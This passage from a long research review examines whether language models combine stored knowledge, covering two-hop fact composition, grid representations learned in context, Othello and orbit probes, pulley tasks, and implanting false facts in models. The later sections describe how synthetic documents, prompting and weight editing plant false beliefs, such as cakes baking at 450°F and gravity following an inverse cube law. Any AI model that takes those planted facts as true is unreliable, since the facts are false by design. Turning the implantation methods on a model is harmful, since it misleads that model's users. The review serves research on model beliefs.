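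In one variation, the researchers passed on the first pass's internal state without converting it to a word vector. That state still identified the right middle term for at least 99.9 per cent of the questions, but the model's accuracy fell to 3 per cent or less. The middle term was present but, in the vocabulary of Lepori and colleagues, inert, because the next step could not use it in that form.

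Real language models learn to predict every token, not only answers, and with this training the success did not last. In the best version of Baton, accuracy rose to 78 per cent on average and then fell to 49 per cent by the end of training, with final results between 14 and 86 per cent across six runs. The models had not forgotten the facts, since they still answered all the single-fact questions correctly. In almost every run they also still found the middle term for at least 86 per cent of the two-hop questions. Supplying the correct middle term raised accuracy by no more than 18 points, so the models failed mostly at the second step.

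Zhang and Chen traced the decline to the parts of the two-hop sentences that come before the answer. After "the mother of Ana's", for example, the next word could be "birthplace", "employer" or many other things, and the model has to spread its prediction over all of them. When they stopped training on these words in two-hop sentences, accuracy stayed at 99 to 100 per cent. They do not know how such training damages the second step. Their models are tiny and all the sentences follow one template, so the same thing may not happen in large models. But the experiment shows that a model can lose the ability to combine facts while still doing equally well on tests of the separate facts.

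### The largest models of 2026

None of the models discussed so far is among the strongest now in use. Gemini 3 Pro, the previous best on two-hop questions answered without written reasoning, scored about 60 per cent. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI introduced in September 2026, scores considerably higher.

In an online post, Subramani compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts. He instructed the models to answer immediately, and OpenAI's system reported no hidden reasoning tokens in any of the 540 trials per model. Several prompts involve a city whose airport is named after an inventor. They ask for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and they differ in how much the model has to work out to identify the city.

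| How the prompt identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The last two prompts differ only in whether the model has to recall that Einstein was born in Ulm. Astra surely learned this fact, yet the extra step cut its accuracy by two-thirds, so it seems to have been near its limit on the number of steps. Subramani puts that limit at about four or five steps for Astra when some of the facts are fairly rare, and at two or three for Sol.

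He describes the test as unsystematic. He wrote the questions himself, so Astra had probably not seen them, but he did not check every fact separately, and Astra may have skipped some steps by guessing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* supports his result with a larger set of tasks. It measures ability as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Astra's horizon without written reasoning was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to predict that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. Astra's scores were much higher on tasks that require several steps in sequence, including look-ups with several hops.

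Given these results, we can't assume that the *ImplicitHop* figures are a limit on language models in general. The strongest model can evidently combine more stored facts than any of the open models tested there. But the questions differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Astra's accuracy also falls as the chain gets longer.

Looping may be part of the reason. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, reports that OpenAI used a looped transformer for part of Astra's architecture. Subramani suggests that looping gives the model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers, which is what the small experiments would lead us to expect. OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general intelligence, but Subramani finds this explanation unconvincing. Raschka notes that repeated layers add hidden computation just as ordinary layers do,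 and that a larger model would have a similar effect. Settling the matter would require comparing Astra with an otherwise identical model without the loop, which only OpenAI could do. Nobody has published interventions on Astra's activations, so we do not know whether it uses one store of facts for every step.

### What changes when the model can write

These difficulties shrink when a model is allowed to reason in writing, as they did for Balesni and colleagues' models. Once the model has written Maro's name, it only has to recall the single fact of where she was born, and it can use all its layers to do so. Writing does with text what Baton does with a word vector. Allen-Zhu describes it as turning reasoning over stored knowledge into reasoning over the context, which is easier.

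The intermediate steps may not need to be written in words. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) presents a method that replaces written steps with internal states. On two sets of two-hop questions, it did about as well as written reasoning and clearly better than other methods that don't use written reasoning. The benefit seems to come from passing on an intermediate result in a form that the model's earlier layers can use.

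One reason to doubt that combining facts in writing counts as integration is that the text may be a by-product. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) holds that the real reasoning happens in the model's hidden states. That can be true of questions the model could have answered directly, but if it is at chance without the text and succeeds with it, the writing must contribute something. We can test a particular case by replacing the author's name in the written reasoning with another author's and checking whether the answer changes to match.

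A more serious doubt is that the model only does two separate look-ups, each of which could come from a narrow mechanism. But the task also requires choosing which look-ups to do. Lampinen and colleagues made that choice for their models by supplying the relevant memory. A model that reasons in writing chooses without this help, by identifying that a question about a novel requires a fact about its author. It then uses content from two settings to answer a question that appeared in neither, which meets the definition of integration used here.

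As with retrieval, however, the model integrates the facts with the help of the text it writes, not through its weights alone. It may also fail when nothing prompts it to start writing. If someone asks for a list of Norwegian novelists, a model that has learned where Maro was born might still leave her out, because it would have to recall her before it could write anything about her.

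## Whether a representation the model has formed is used in a new task

A model can identify the right middle term and still fail because the next step can't use it in that form. Similarly, a model may learn the structure of a whole situation but fail to use it in a new task that depends on it. In Lepori and colleagues' terms, the representation may be deployable in the task that produced it but inert (without effect) in the new one. A museum visitor may use her sense of the layout to find her way back to the entrance, yet be unable to say which room is above the café.

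The three views predict different results. If models rely on shared representations, a structure a model has learned should help with any task that needs it, whereas if they rely on separate mechanisms, it should help only with tasks like the original one. The third view predicts that models will use the structure freely when the information is in the prompt.

### A grid in the activations

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. They took a random walk on the grid, moving at each step to a word directly beside, above or below the current one, and listed the words they passed. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, received only this list and had to predict the next word. Its score was the total probability it gave to the last word's neighbours, all of which are valid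 answers.

The model learned to do this well once the list was long enough. Park and colleagues also averaged its recent activations for each word and plotted the averages along their first two principal components, the two directions in which they varied most. In a late layer, the plot looked like the grid.

They measured the fit with the Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbouring words have similar activations:

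E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the average activation for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Lepori and colleagues divide this by the same sum over all pairs of words, so that the overall size of the activations doesn't matter. They add a second measure, the distance correlation, which compares the distance between two words' activations with the number of steps between the words on the grid. In an invented example, three words, A, B and C, are in a row, and each word's activation is a single number.

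| Activations for A, B and C | Energy as a share of the total | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 (the right order) | 2/6 = 0.33 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 1 (the wrong order) | 5/6 = 0.83 | −0.5 |

In Llama, the energy reached its lowest point shortly before the score began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganises its representations to fit the grid, and that this allows it to perform the task. In a preliminary causal test, they changed the first two principal components of the current word's activation to match those of another word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word 57 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent without the change. They claim only that these components have some causal role.

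### Predicting the next word after a delay

Lepori and colleagues repeated the experiment with three sizes of Gemma 3 and with OLMo 2 13B, all open models. They used grids of 16 and 25 words, and lines of the same sizes, for which the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours. The models' activations generally came to match these structures too.

They then varied when the model had to make its prediction. In one condition, the walk was part of the model's own reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and a few formatting markers separated its last word from the answer. The models reliably named a valid neighbour when they could continue the walk directly but struggled when the markers came in between, although their activations matched the grid about equally well in both conditions. Longer walks did not help.

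A model that was consulting a map should cope with a few formatting markers. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) argues that the model needs no map even when it continues the walk directly. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so a model that has seen "apple bird" can predict "bird" the next time it reaches "apple", and "bird" will be a valid next word. The same mechanism completes A B C A B with C. Attention heads called previous-token heads do its first step, and others called induction heads do the second.

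Arditi switched off the heads that did this most strongly in Llama 3.1 8B and measured the score on the 4-by-4 grid.

| Heads switched off | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads of other kinds | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

Without the top 32 induction heads, the activations still formed a grid although the score had fallen by more than half. Without the top 32 previous-token heads, the grid broke up. Arditi suggests that the grid is a by-product of these heads, which mix each word's activation with that of the word before it, always a neighbour. To test the idea, he gave each of the 16 words a random vector e_i and added the average vector of its neighbours:

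ẽ_i = e_i + average of e_j over the neighbours j of i

The random vectors showed no structure, but after this single step their first two principal components formed a clear grid.

The copying account would also explain why a delay is so harmful. An induction head matches the current token to its earlier occurrences, and after the delay the current token is a formatting marker instead of the last word of the walk.

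Some evidence fits this explanation less well. Park and colleagues had already calculated how quickly a model would improve if it copied perfectly after seeing a word once or twice, but Llama's score rose slowly at first and then fast. This rules out perfect copying, though real heads may need more examples before they copy reliably. Arditi acknowledges that previous-token heads work from the start of the list, so mixing alone does not explain why the grid appears only after many words. In the online follow-up *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, jackransome points out that the two plotted components may be only part of a larger representation, so removing them could leave the rest intact.

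Park and colleagues' causal test is also inconclusive. The components they changed probably help to identify the current word as well, so changing them may only have made the induction heads look up a different word.

### Applying a rule to the grid

The task of continuing the walk produced the representation. To test whether models could use it for something else, Lepori and colleagues devised a task called adaptive world modelling. The prompt contains a walk, followed by several pairs of words from around the grid that illustrate a rule, and the model must then complete a new pair. Under the one-step rule, each word goes with the one directly below it. Under the two-step rule, each word goes with the one two places below it, so if a column contains "apple", "sand", "lamp" and "river", from top to bottom, "apple" goes with "lamp" and "sand" with "river". On the 5-by-5 grid, there was also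 a rule of two steps down and one across.

A model can do fairly well on the one-step rule without discovering it, because the right answer is always a neighbour of the word in the question. On a line of 16 words, 15 have a word after them. The first of these has only one neighbour, so a guess among its neighbours is always right, and the other 14 have two. Guessing therefore scores

(1 + 14 × ½) / 15 = 53.3 per cent

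The same strategy scores 52.1 per cent on the longer line, 33.3 per cent on the 4-by-4 grid and 31.2 per cent on the 5-by-5 grid.

The open models did poorly overall. On the 4-by-4 grid they reached about 40 per cent under both rules, which is only slightly better than guessing for the one-step rule. Under the two-step rule, the two words of a pair never appear next to each other in the walk, but a model could still narrow down the answer without using the grid. The rule links the eight words in the upper half of the grid to the eight in the lower half, and the prompt gives six of the eight pairs. Those pairs and the word in the question account for 13 of the 16 words, so a model that guessed among the other three would be right a third of the time. We don't know whether the models did this, but 40 per cent is weak evidence that they used the grid.

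The models might have failed because they couldn't work out the rule. To check, the researchers replaced the walk with a list of each word's coordinates. Accuracy rose substantially, and some models exceeded 75 per cent on the 4-by-4 grid. So the models can find such a rule when they have an explicit map. Coordinates also make the task easier by showing which direction is down, which a model given a walk has to work out from the pairs.

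The researchers also found that activations for the words in the example pairs matched the grid less well than activations for the same words in the walk. They take this as evidence that the models do not carry the representation over to the new task. We would also expect this result if the grid comes from mixing each word with the one before it, since the words in a pair are not neighbours under the two-step rule. Showing the model three worked examples of the whole task first did not help, nor did longer walks.

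### Models that can reason in writing

Lepori and colleagues then gave the task to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. All four could reason in writing before they answered, so in principle they could have listed each word's neighbours and drawn the map. Some did much better than the open models on lines, but accuracy collapsed on the grids. Both Gemini models scored at or near 100 per cent when they had the coordinates, so they could apply the rule.

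The researchers could not examine these models' activations, so they asked the Gemini models to describe the structure behind a walk and accepted any answer that mentioned a grid of the right size. Most, but not all, of the answers were right. A model can recognise that there is a grid without knowing where each word belongs, so the share of right answers overstates how often the models had a usable map. In the main task, telling all four models the size of the grid and that the rule linked positions improved their accuracy but did not make it perfect.

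Written reasoning had mixed effects. Limiting it to 128 tokens often made Gemini 2.5 Pro perform worse, but removing it often improved Gemini 2.5 Flash. All four models date from 2025, so these results may not hold for the strongest models of 2026. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses the grid-tracing task to compare newer designs, but it scores them on the probability they assign to valid next words, and a model can also score well on this by copying.

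These results suggest a second qualification to the third view, which is that models don't necessarily use information well just because it is somewhere in the prompt. The models used the layout of the grid well when the prompt stated it, but badly when they had to infer it from a walk. In the experiments with Claude's J-space, one change to a concept altered the answers to several questions, but those concepts were familiar and had one-word names. "The second row of this grid" has no one-word name, and the model may have no existing operations that can read it.

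Even if the grid in the activations was only a by-product, the poor performance is a failure of integration under the definition used here, because what the model learned from the walk helps it to continue the walk and does little for another task. But the by-product account changes the explanation. Lepori and colleagues interpret the model as having a map that it doesn't use, while Arditi interprets it as having a record of which words follow which, in which a researcher can see a map.

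One could test this by copying each word's activation from the walk into the example pairs. If accuracy rose, the model could use the representation but had lacked it where it was needed. Lepori and colleagues suggest a related remedy, making the representation available to earlier layers, but have not tested it.

### Teaching a model a new task about a familiar world

In these experiments, the model had to learn a new structure from the prompt alone. A model might make better use of a structure it has learned over long training. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with a method they call an inductive-bias probe. They taught the model a new task from a few examples and examined how it extended them to other cases, rather than reading its activations as an ordinary probe does.

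They applied it to the board game Othello, in which different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers give every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on 100 labelled sequences. They then record its answers for other sequences, and repeat the process with 100 different sets of labels. If the model relies on the board, two sequences that lead to the same board should receive the same answer. Two that lead to different boards should often receive different ones. This gives two scores:

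R-IB = P[same answer | same board]

D-IB = 1 − P[same answer | different boards]

The researchers rescale both measures so that 0 means no better than an uninformative model and 1 means perfect. Both measures are needed because a model that always answers 0 respects the board perfectly even though it distinguishes nothing.

A transformer trained on 20 million games chose legal moves 99.9 per cent of the time. But it was no better than a transformer without this training at giving the same board the same answer (scoring 0.70 against 0.71), and worse at telling different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84). It was especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the trained model relies more on what it needs to predict a legal move than on the full board.

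Random labels are an unusual test, though, because no one has a reason to predict them. The researchers also fine-tuned the models to predict which player had more pieces on the board. The transformer first trained on games was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the one that was not. So learning to predict moves helped with a different question about the board, even if the model's representation was incomplete. This fits the earlier experiments on Othello-GPT, in which changing the represented board changed the predicted moves. Vafa and colleagues found that models with better probe scores tended to do better on such questions.

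### From orbits to forces

Their best-known experiment concerns planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force between the sun and each planet:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also answers questions about things other than orbits.

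Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions (R² > 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it to predict the forces in our own solar system, using 1 per cent of the true force values, but it predicted the forces poorly.

To see what law the model was following, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of systems, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They also gave it two true values for each test system, so that it mainly had to work out how the force changes with distance. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. For a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities,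 the search found Newton's law every time.

This is good evidence that accurate prediction in one task need not help with a closely related one. It is less clear that the model had a representation it failed to use, because a model can predict an orbit by continuing an ellipse, as Kepler did, without representing any force. Such a model would have no representation of force to use in the new task.

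In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to a more basic problem, the model's inaccurate map of space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis of space into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Every token starts with a random vector, so the model starts with no information about which bins are next to each other. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues found that, after training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these vectors only roughly, with an R² of about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clumps. Without an accurate map, a model can't calculate distances reliably, and the force depends on distance.

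They then trained transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the training sequences so that small errors did not build up. These models learned to fit ellipses. When the researchers also restricted attention to the most recent positions, the models developed representations of force. A model given a long stretch of an orbit can continue the curve, while one given only the last few positions has to compute the planet's acceleration. The same kind of network can therefore form either representation, depending on what its task requires. The original result seems to reflect how that model was built and trained at least as much as whether transformers use what they represent.

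Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the strength at the others. Most of the predictions were poor. These models can surely state Newton's law, but they were not told that the numbers were forces. They may have failed to recognise that the law was relevant, which would be a failure to use knowledge rather than a lack of it.

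### Counting pulleys

*LLM world models are mental* (Robertson and Wolff, 2025) shows how a model can do reasonably well on a new mechanical reasoning task with a cruder rule. Robertson and Wolff tested language models on pulley systems, which psychologists have long used to study how people imagine machines at work. A system's mechanical advantage is the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. With an advantage of 2, a person needs half the force but has to pull the rope twice as far. The models received the systems as code in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams, rather than as pictures. The researchers thought the models were unlikely to have seen problems of this kind in TikZ during training.

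The first experiment used 810 diagrams with advantages from 1 to 5. GPT-4, a version of GPT-4 with vision, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus gave the right number 23 to 26 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Their estimates depended most strongly on the number of pulleys and hardly at all on irrelevant details such as the height of the ceiling. More pulleys usually mean a greater advantage, but some only change the direction of the rope. The models seem to have counted pulleys instead of working out how the system moves.

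The other two experiments removed this shortcut by pairing each working system with a useless one that had the same number of pulleys. The model had to choose the system with the greater mechanical advantage or, in the last experiment, the one that needed less force to lift the weight.

| The useless system | Average accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Parts placed at random | 80.7% | 50% |
| Parts connected, but pulling the rope does not move the weight | 50.8% | 50% |

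The models could tell an orderly system from a jumbled one, but not a working system from one that only looked as if it worked. In the last experiment, GPT-4o was right 55.3 per cent of the time, slightly better than chance, but it did not tend to succeed on the same pairs when the researchers swapped left and right, so its score was probably luck.

We would expect this pattern from separate mechanisms that each work in a limited range of cases. But these models are now several generations old, and Robertson and Wolff did not examine their internals, so we don't know what the models represented. The models may also have misread the code. A model that has an accurate representation of how pulleys work could still fail if it can't work out from a list of coordinates which rope passes over which wheel. Describing the same systems in words would help to separate errors in reading the code from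 errors in reasoning about pulleys, much as stating the coordinates did for the grid.

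## Whether a newly taught fact changes what follows from it

When a model learns a new fact, its answers to questions that depend on that fact should change too. The invented model Stepwise changed its answers this way after the border change, but Joined did not. Researchers run similar tests on real models, often with false facts.

Teaching a model a new fact should change every answer that depends on that fact if the model relies on shared representations, but only the answers to questions like those in training if it relies on many separate mechanisms. On the third view, a false fact should easily affect the answers that depend on it when it is in the prompt, and affect them much less when it is in the weights.

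### From an oven setting to a repair budget

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught models that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. This fact affects the answers to some questions more directly than others.

| Question | What should change |
|---|---|
| At what temperature should I bake a cake? | The answer is now 450°F |
| What heat precautions does a commercial bakery need? | Staff work with hotter ovens, so the precautions should be stricter |
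| Roughly how much does a bakery spend on maintaining its equipment? | Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so the estimate should be higher |

A model could answer the first question by repeating a sentence from training. The last question requires a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from general knowledge, in which the model has to consider how heat affects an oven's lifespan and what that costs. The new fact should change only the answers it is relevant to. If the model also raised its estimate of a bookshop's repair bill, it would be applying the fact too broadly.

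### Three ways to implant a fact

Slocum and colleagues measure belief depth, which is how much a taught fact behaves like knowledge from the original training. They test whether the model uses the fact in related tasks (generality), whether it keeps to the fact under scrutiny (robustness), and whether its internal representation of the fact resembles those of true statements. Generality is closest to integration as defined here. Robustness matters because a model that is treating the fact as true only for the sake of the conversation might use it widely and then drop it when challenged.

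They compared three methods on 24 false facts, mostly by implanting one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model.

- *Prompting.* Another language model wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- *Direct editing.* A method called AlphaEdit treats a weight matrix as a store of associations. It looks for a new matrix W′ such that W′k ≈ v′, where k represents the subject (the best temperature for baking cakes) and v′ represents the new answer (450°F).
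- *Synthetic documents.* The researchers described, in several paragraphs, a world in which the fact is true. A language model turned this into 40,000 textbook passages, news articles and other documents. They then fine-tuned Llama on these and 40,000 ordinary web texts.

| Method | Does the model use the fact in related tasks? | Does it keep the fact when challenged? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Usually | Often not |
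| Direct editing | Mostly not | No |
| Synthetic documents | Usually | Usually |

The challenges included a warning that the model had just learned something false, a request to find the errors in a text that assumed the fact, and a four-turn debate with another model. Longer reasoning made little difference. When the researchers let a document-trained Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, it changed sides partway through in at most 10 per cent of cases. In one example, it described 350°F as common advice but still chose 450°F.

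Judging by the equation, direct editing may have done badly because it changes what the matrix returns for one subject, but a question about oven repairs produces a different k, for which the matrix may return much the same result as before. *New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) cites several studies in which edited models reasoned incoherently on multi-hop questions. However, the comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because it is designed for short associations and the researchers had to break each description into single sentences. The model could not connect sentences that had too little context, and too much context made the representation of the subject noisy. The result is therefore stronger evidence about complex stories than about simple facts.

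### Facts that did not take

The success of synthetic documents depended on how plausible the fact was. The most plausible facts were events dated after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Next came false versions of earlier events, then technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible facts, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

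Probes showed the same pattern. A standard truth probe usually classified the implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. For a harder test, the researchers taught a smaller model 20 false and 20 true facts and trained probes to separate true statements from false ones across many topics. On topics left out of their training, these probes still identified most of the false facts, but they missed all the events after the cutoff and three of the five earlier events. The synthetic documents used unusually many words for surprise, and the probes may have picked up on that, so detecting a false fact does not prove that the model disbelieves it.

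The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. We would expect some resistance from a model whose knowledge is integrated, since a false law of gravity conflicts with much else that it has learned. But such a model should not rely on the law in one task and reject it in another.

The researchers also put a notice at the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Models could point out the notice when asked about a document, yet training on the documents still implanted all but the most blatant falsehoods about as well as it did without the notice. The models do not seem to have applied the notice to the false claims during training.

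### What the documents already said

These results may not show integration. The descriptions used to write the documents included possible implications of the fact, so a document-trained model that gives an implication may be repeating what it read.

One false fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. According to the description, trading firms had built this into their algorithms, and one fund's predictions had improved by 23 per cent. When the model had to improve a trading algorithm in a later test, it proposed building in the effect. When it had to advise a university on its finance courses, it repeated the 23 per cent figure. The model applied the material to new requests, but the documents had already contained most of the reasoning.

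A language model judged whether each Fermi estimate fitted the false fact or the truth better, so an answer could also count as a success because it mentioned the fact, even if the calculation did not depend on it. In one published example, models had to estimate the income of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The document-trained model arrived at $66 million and the prompted model at $23 million, and both mentioned the Fibonacci effect as a reason for demand. The edited model arrived at $23.4 million without mentioning it, so in this one example the fact made no obvious difference to the prompted model's figure. A better test would compare each figure with the original model's estimate and check whether it moved as predicted.

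Several controls address the worry that the training documents state the implications outright. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied their diversity; the least diverse set contained only simple paraphrases of the description. Diversity made little difference on direct questions but greatly improved performance on the tests of generality. The researchers conclude that diverse documents force a model to connect the fact with its other knowledge. But diverse documents are also more likely to state implications, so this control does not separate the two explanations.

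After training the models only on English documents, they also asked questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, and the models gave the false answers about as often as in English. The models were therefore not just repeating English sentences, but they could still have been translating a conclusion that the documents stated.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, ran a more direct control on small Qwen3 models. One invented fact was that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. The models had to recall the fact, recognise it when reworded, apply it, combine it with other knowledge and contrast it with how ordinary metals behave. One question was whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, which is cold enough to melt it.

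Strict scoring required the right conclusion, while lenient scoring also accepted a statement of the fact itself. The difference between the scores indicates how often a model can state a fact but not use it:

accuracy gap = lenient accuracy − strict accuracy

When the researchers trained a model repeatedly on one sentence in two formats, the gap was 26 to 28 percentage points. With 24 varied examples, it was 3 to 4 points. Some of these examples stated consequences of the fact, so the researchers trained another model on 24 varied examples that only recalled or reworded it. This reduced the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points, so most of the improvement did not require examples that stated consequences. However, the gap could also be smaller because a model stated the fact less often.

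*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) provides another kind of control. Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model on documents about roughly a thousand false facts, with the relevant fact placed before each document in a marked part of the prompt. They then used that part of the prompt for new false facts that no training document had covered. For most kinds of fact, the model drew implications and made Fermi estimates from the new fact nearly as often as a model trained on documents about it. The model could not have learned those implications from a document. But the new fact was in the prompt during the test, so the result shows only that a model can work out the consequences of what it is reading, as the third view predicts, and not that it can do the same with a fact in its weights.

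After these controls, there is reasonable evidence that a model can use a fact in its weights to draw simple conclusions that the training text did not state. The evidence is much weaker for conclusions further removed from the fact. In the cake example, a researcher could test for these by removing every mention of equipment and costs from the documents and checking whether the model's estimate of the maintenance budget still rose.

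### How far a change spreads

An informal online experiment used a probe to measure neighbouring beliefs in two small Llama 3 models after training them on a false fact. The models were taught wrong baking instructions, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, or the claim that the results of calculations depend on where one is. For each false fact, the experimenter prepared 20 statements that would be more likely if it were true. For example, if astronomers had found a new dwarf planet, schools would be more likely to have changed their science curricula. The table shows how much the probe's average probability that these statements are true changed after training.

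| False fact | 3 billion parameters: the fact itself | 3 billion: related statements | 8 billion parameters: the fact itself | 8 billion: related statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking instructions | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| Dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Calculations | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

In the smaller model, related statements changed each time, but unrelated statements changed too. In the larger model, unrelated statements changed little, but related ones became more likely in only one case. The dwarf planet is a poor test because the probe rated its discovery as likely even before training. With so few facts and no intervention on the activations, the experiment mainly shows that a large change in a fact need not carry over to related statements.

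*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a paper from a 2026 machine-learning workshop, compares facts with preferences. The researchers trained some models on liberal or conservative conversations. The effect of this training weakened on questions further from the training topics, but still appeared in a separate task that measured gender bias. They trained other models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis. This changed the models' attitudes on closely related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in practical tasks.

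The researchers conclude that stated preferences carry over to actions more readily than beliefs taught through documents. The two kinds of training also differed in topic and format, either of which could have contributed to the result. A fact doesn't determine an action by itself. A model could accept new claims about factory farms and still plan the same menu, because accepting them doesn't settle how much weight it gives animal welfare. So unchanged behaviour is weaker evidence against integration here than an unchanged maintenance budget would be in the cake example.

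Training can also make a model bring up a fact where it isn't needed. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a false account of how the drug Relyvrio won approval. When they asked it for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, it worked the drug's trial results into the story. Mixing in ordinary web text and starting each synthetic document with a fixed marker made this less common, but it still happened somewhat more often than in the original model. A model that mentions a fact unnecessarily may also score well on tests of generality without reasoning from the fact.

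Teaching a model a new fact can also damage its unrelated knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various people, places and things were real. Models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, while the model trained to accept facts from its prompt kept most of this ability.

### Reading the news and training on it

Park and colleagues compared giving a model a new fact in its prompt with fine-tuning the model on that fact. Their *New News* dataset has 75 invented but plausible news items about mathematics, programming, discoveries, records and public events, with five multiple-choice questions about the consequences of each. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and the model must then work out the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. They tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.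 Those with at least 3 billion answered well when the news was in the prompt but poorly after ordinary fine-tuning on it.

The researchers then had each model read the news and write its own training material, as paraphrases, implications, or questions and answers. Training on the questions and answers worked best. On mathematics and programming, larger models trained this way did almost as well as they did with the news in the prompt. The improvement was generally smaller in the other areas. Each model had worked out consequences while the news was in its prompt, and training then moved them into its weights. This training may have taught the implications directly, as before, though a model that has seen several worked examples of addiplication still needs a general rule to answer with new numbers.

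This training almost completely failed when the news appeared above each question and answer, an effect the researchers call contextual shadowing. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.25 without the news and 0.98 with it. The loss, −ln p, is 1.39 without the news and 0.02 with it, so the model has almost nothing left to learn when the news is above the question. Textbooks often define a term and then use it, and Lampinen and colleagues found that models learn to use information in the prompt from such documents. These documents may be much less effective at getting that information into the weights.

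### One fact after another

O'Neill and colleagues also taught a model with 4 billion parameters 20 facts in succession, updating its weights after each one. They then strictly scored its answers to questions about the first 19. The model answered 1 per cent of the questions correctly when they had taught each fact by repeating one sentence, and 46 per cent when they had used varied examples. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has the fact in its prompt, resulted in between 13 and 31 per cent correct answers.

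To find out why varied examples helped, the researchers taught a model one fact and then ten others, varying the two stages separately. The table shows how often the model still answered questions about the first fact correctly.

| How the model learned the first fact | Later facts taught by repetition | Later facts taught by varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

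Whether a fact stayed usable depended almost entirely on how the model learned later facts. When a model trained by repetition failed every question about a fact, a sentence stating that fact typically kept 69 per cent of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned it. In about two-thirds of the wrong answers, the model gave content from a later fact. The model therefore seems to have retained something of the earlier facts without being able to use it, though the likelihood of one sentence is weak evidence that a fact is stored.

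Damage to the model's general abilities may explain part of the loss. Even after the researchers taught it 20 facts through varied examples, its average score on an unrelated set of problems had fallen from 81.0 to 62.3 per cent, and it had become worse at using new facts given in its prompt. Repetition changed the weights more than varied examples did, which could cause more forgetting.

### Beliefs or belief-like tendencies

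Someone who repeated some of the early experiments with synthetic documents argued online that language models have only a loose collection of belief-like tendencies, not clear-cut beliefs that we can check. When the critic told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that honey spoils quickly, the model scored 100 per cent on four tests that researchers had used to measure belief. Such tests can't distinguish a model that believes something from one that is acting as if it did.

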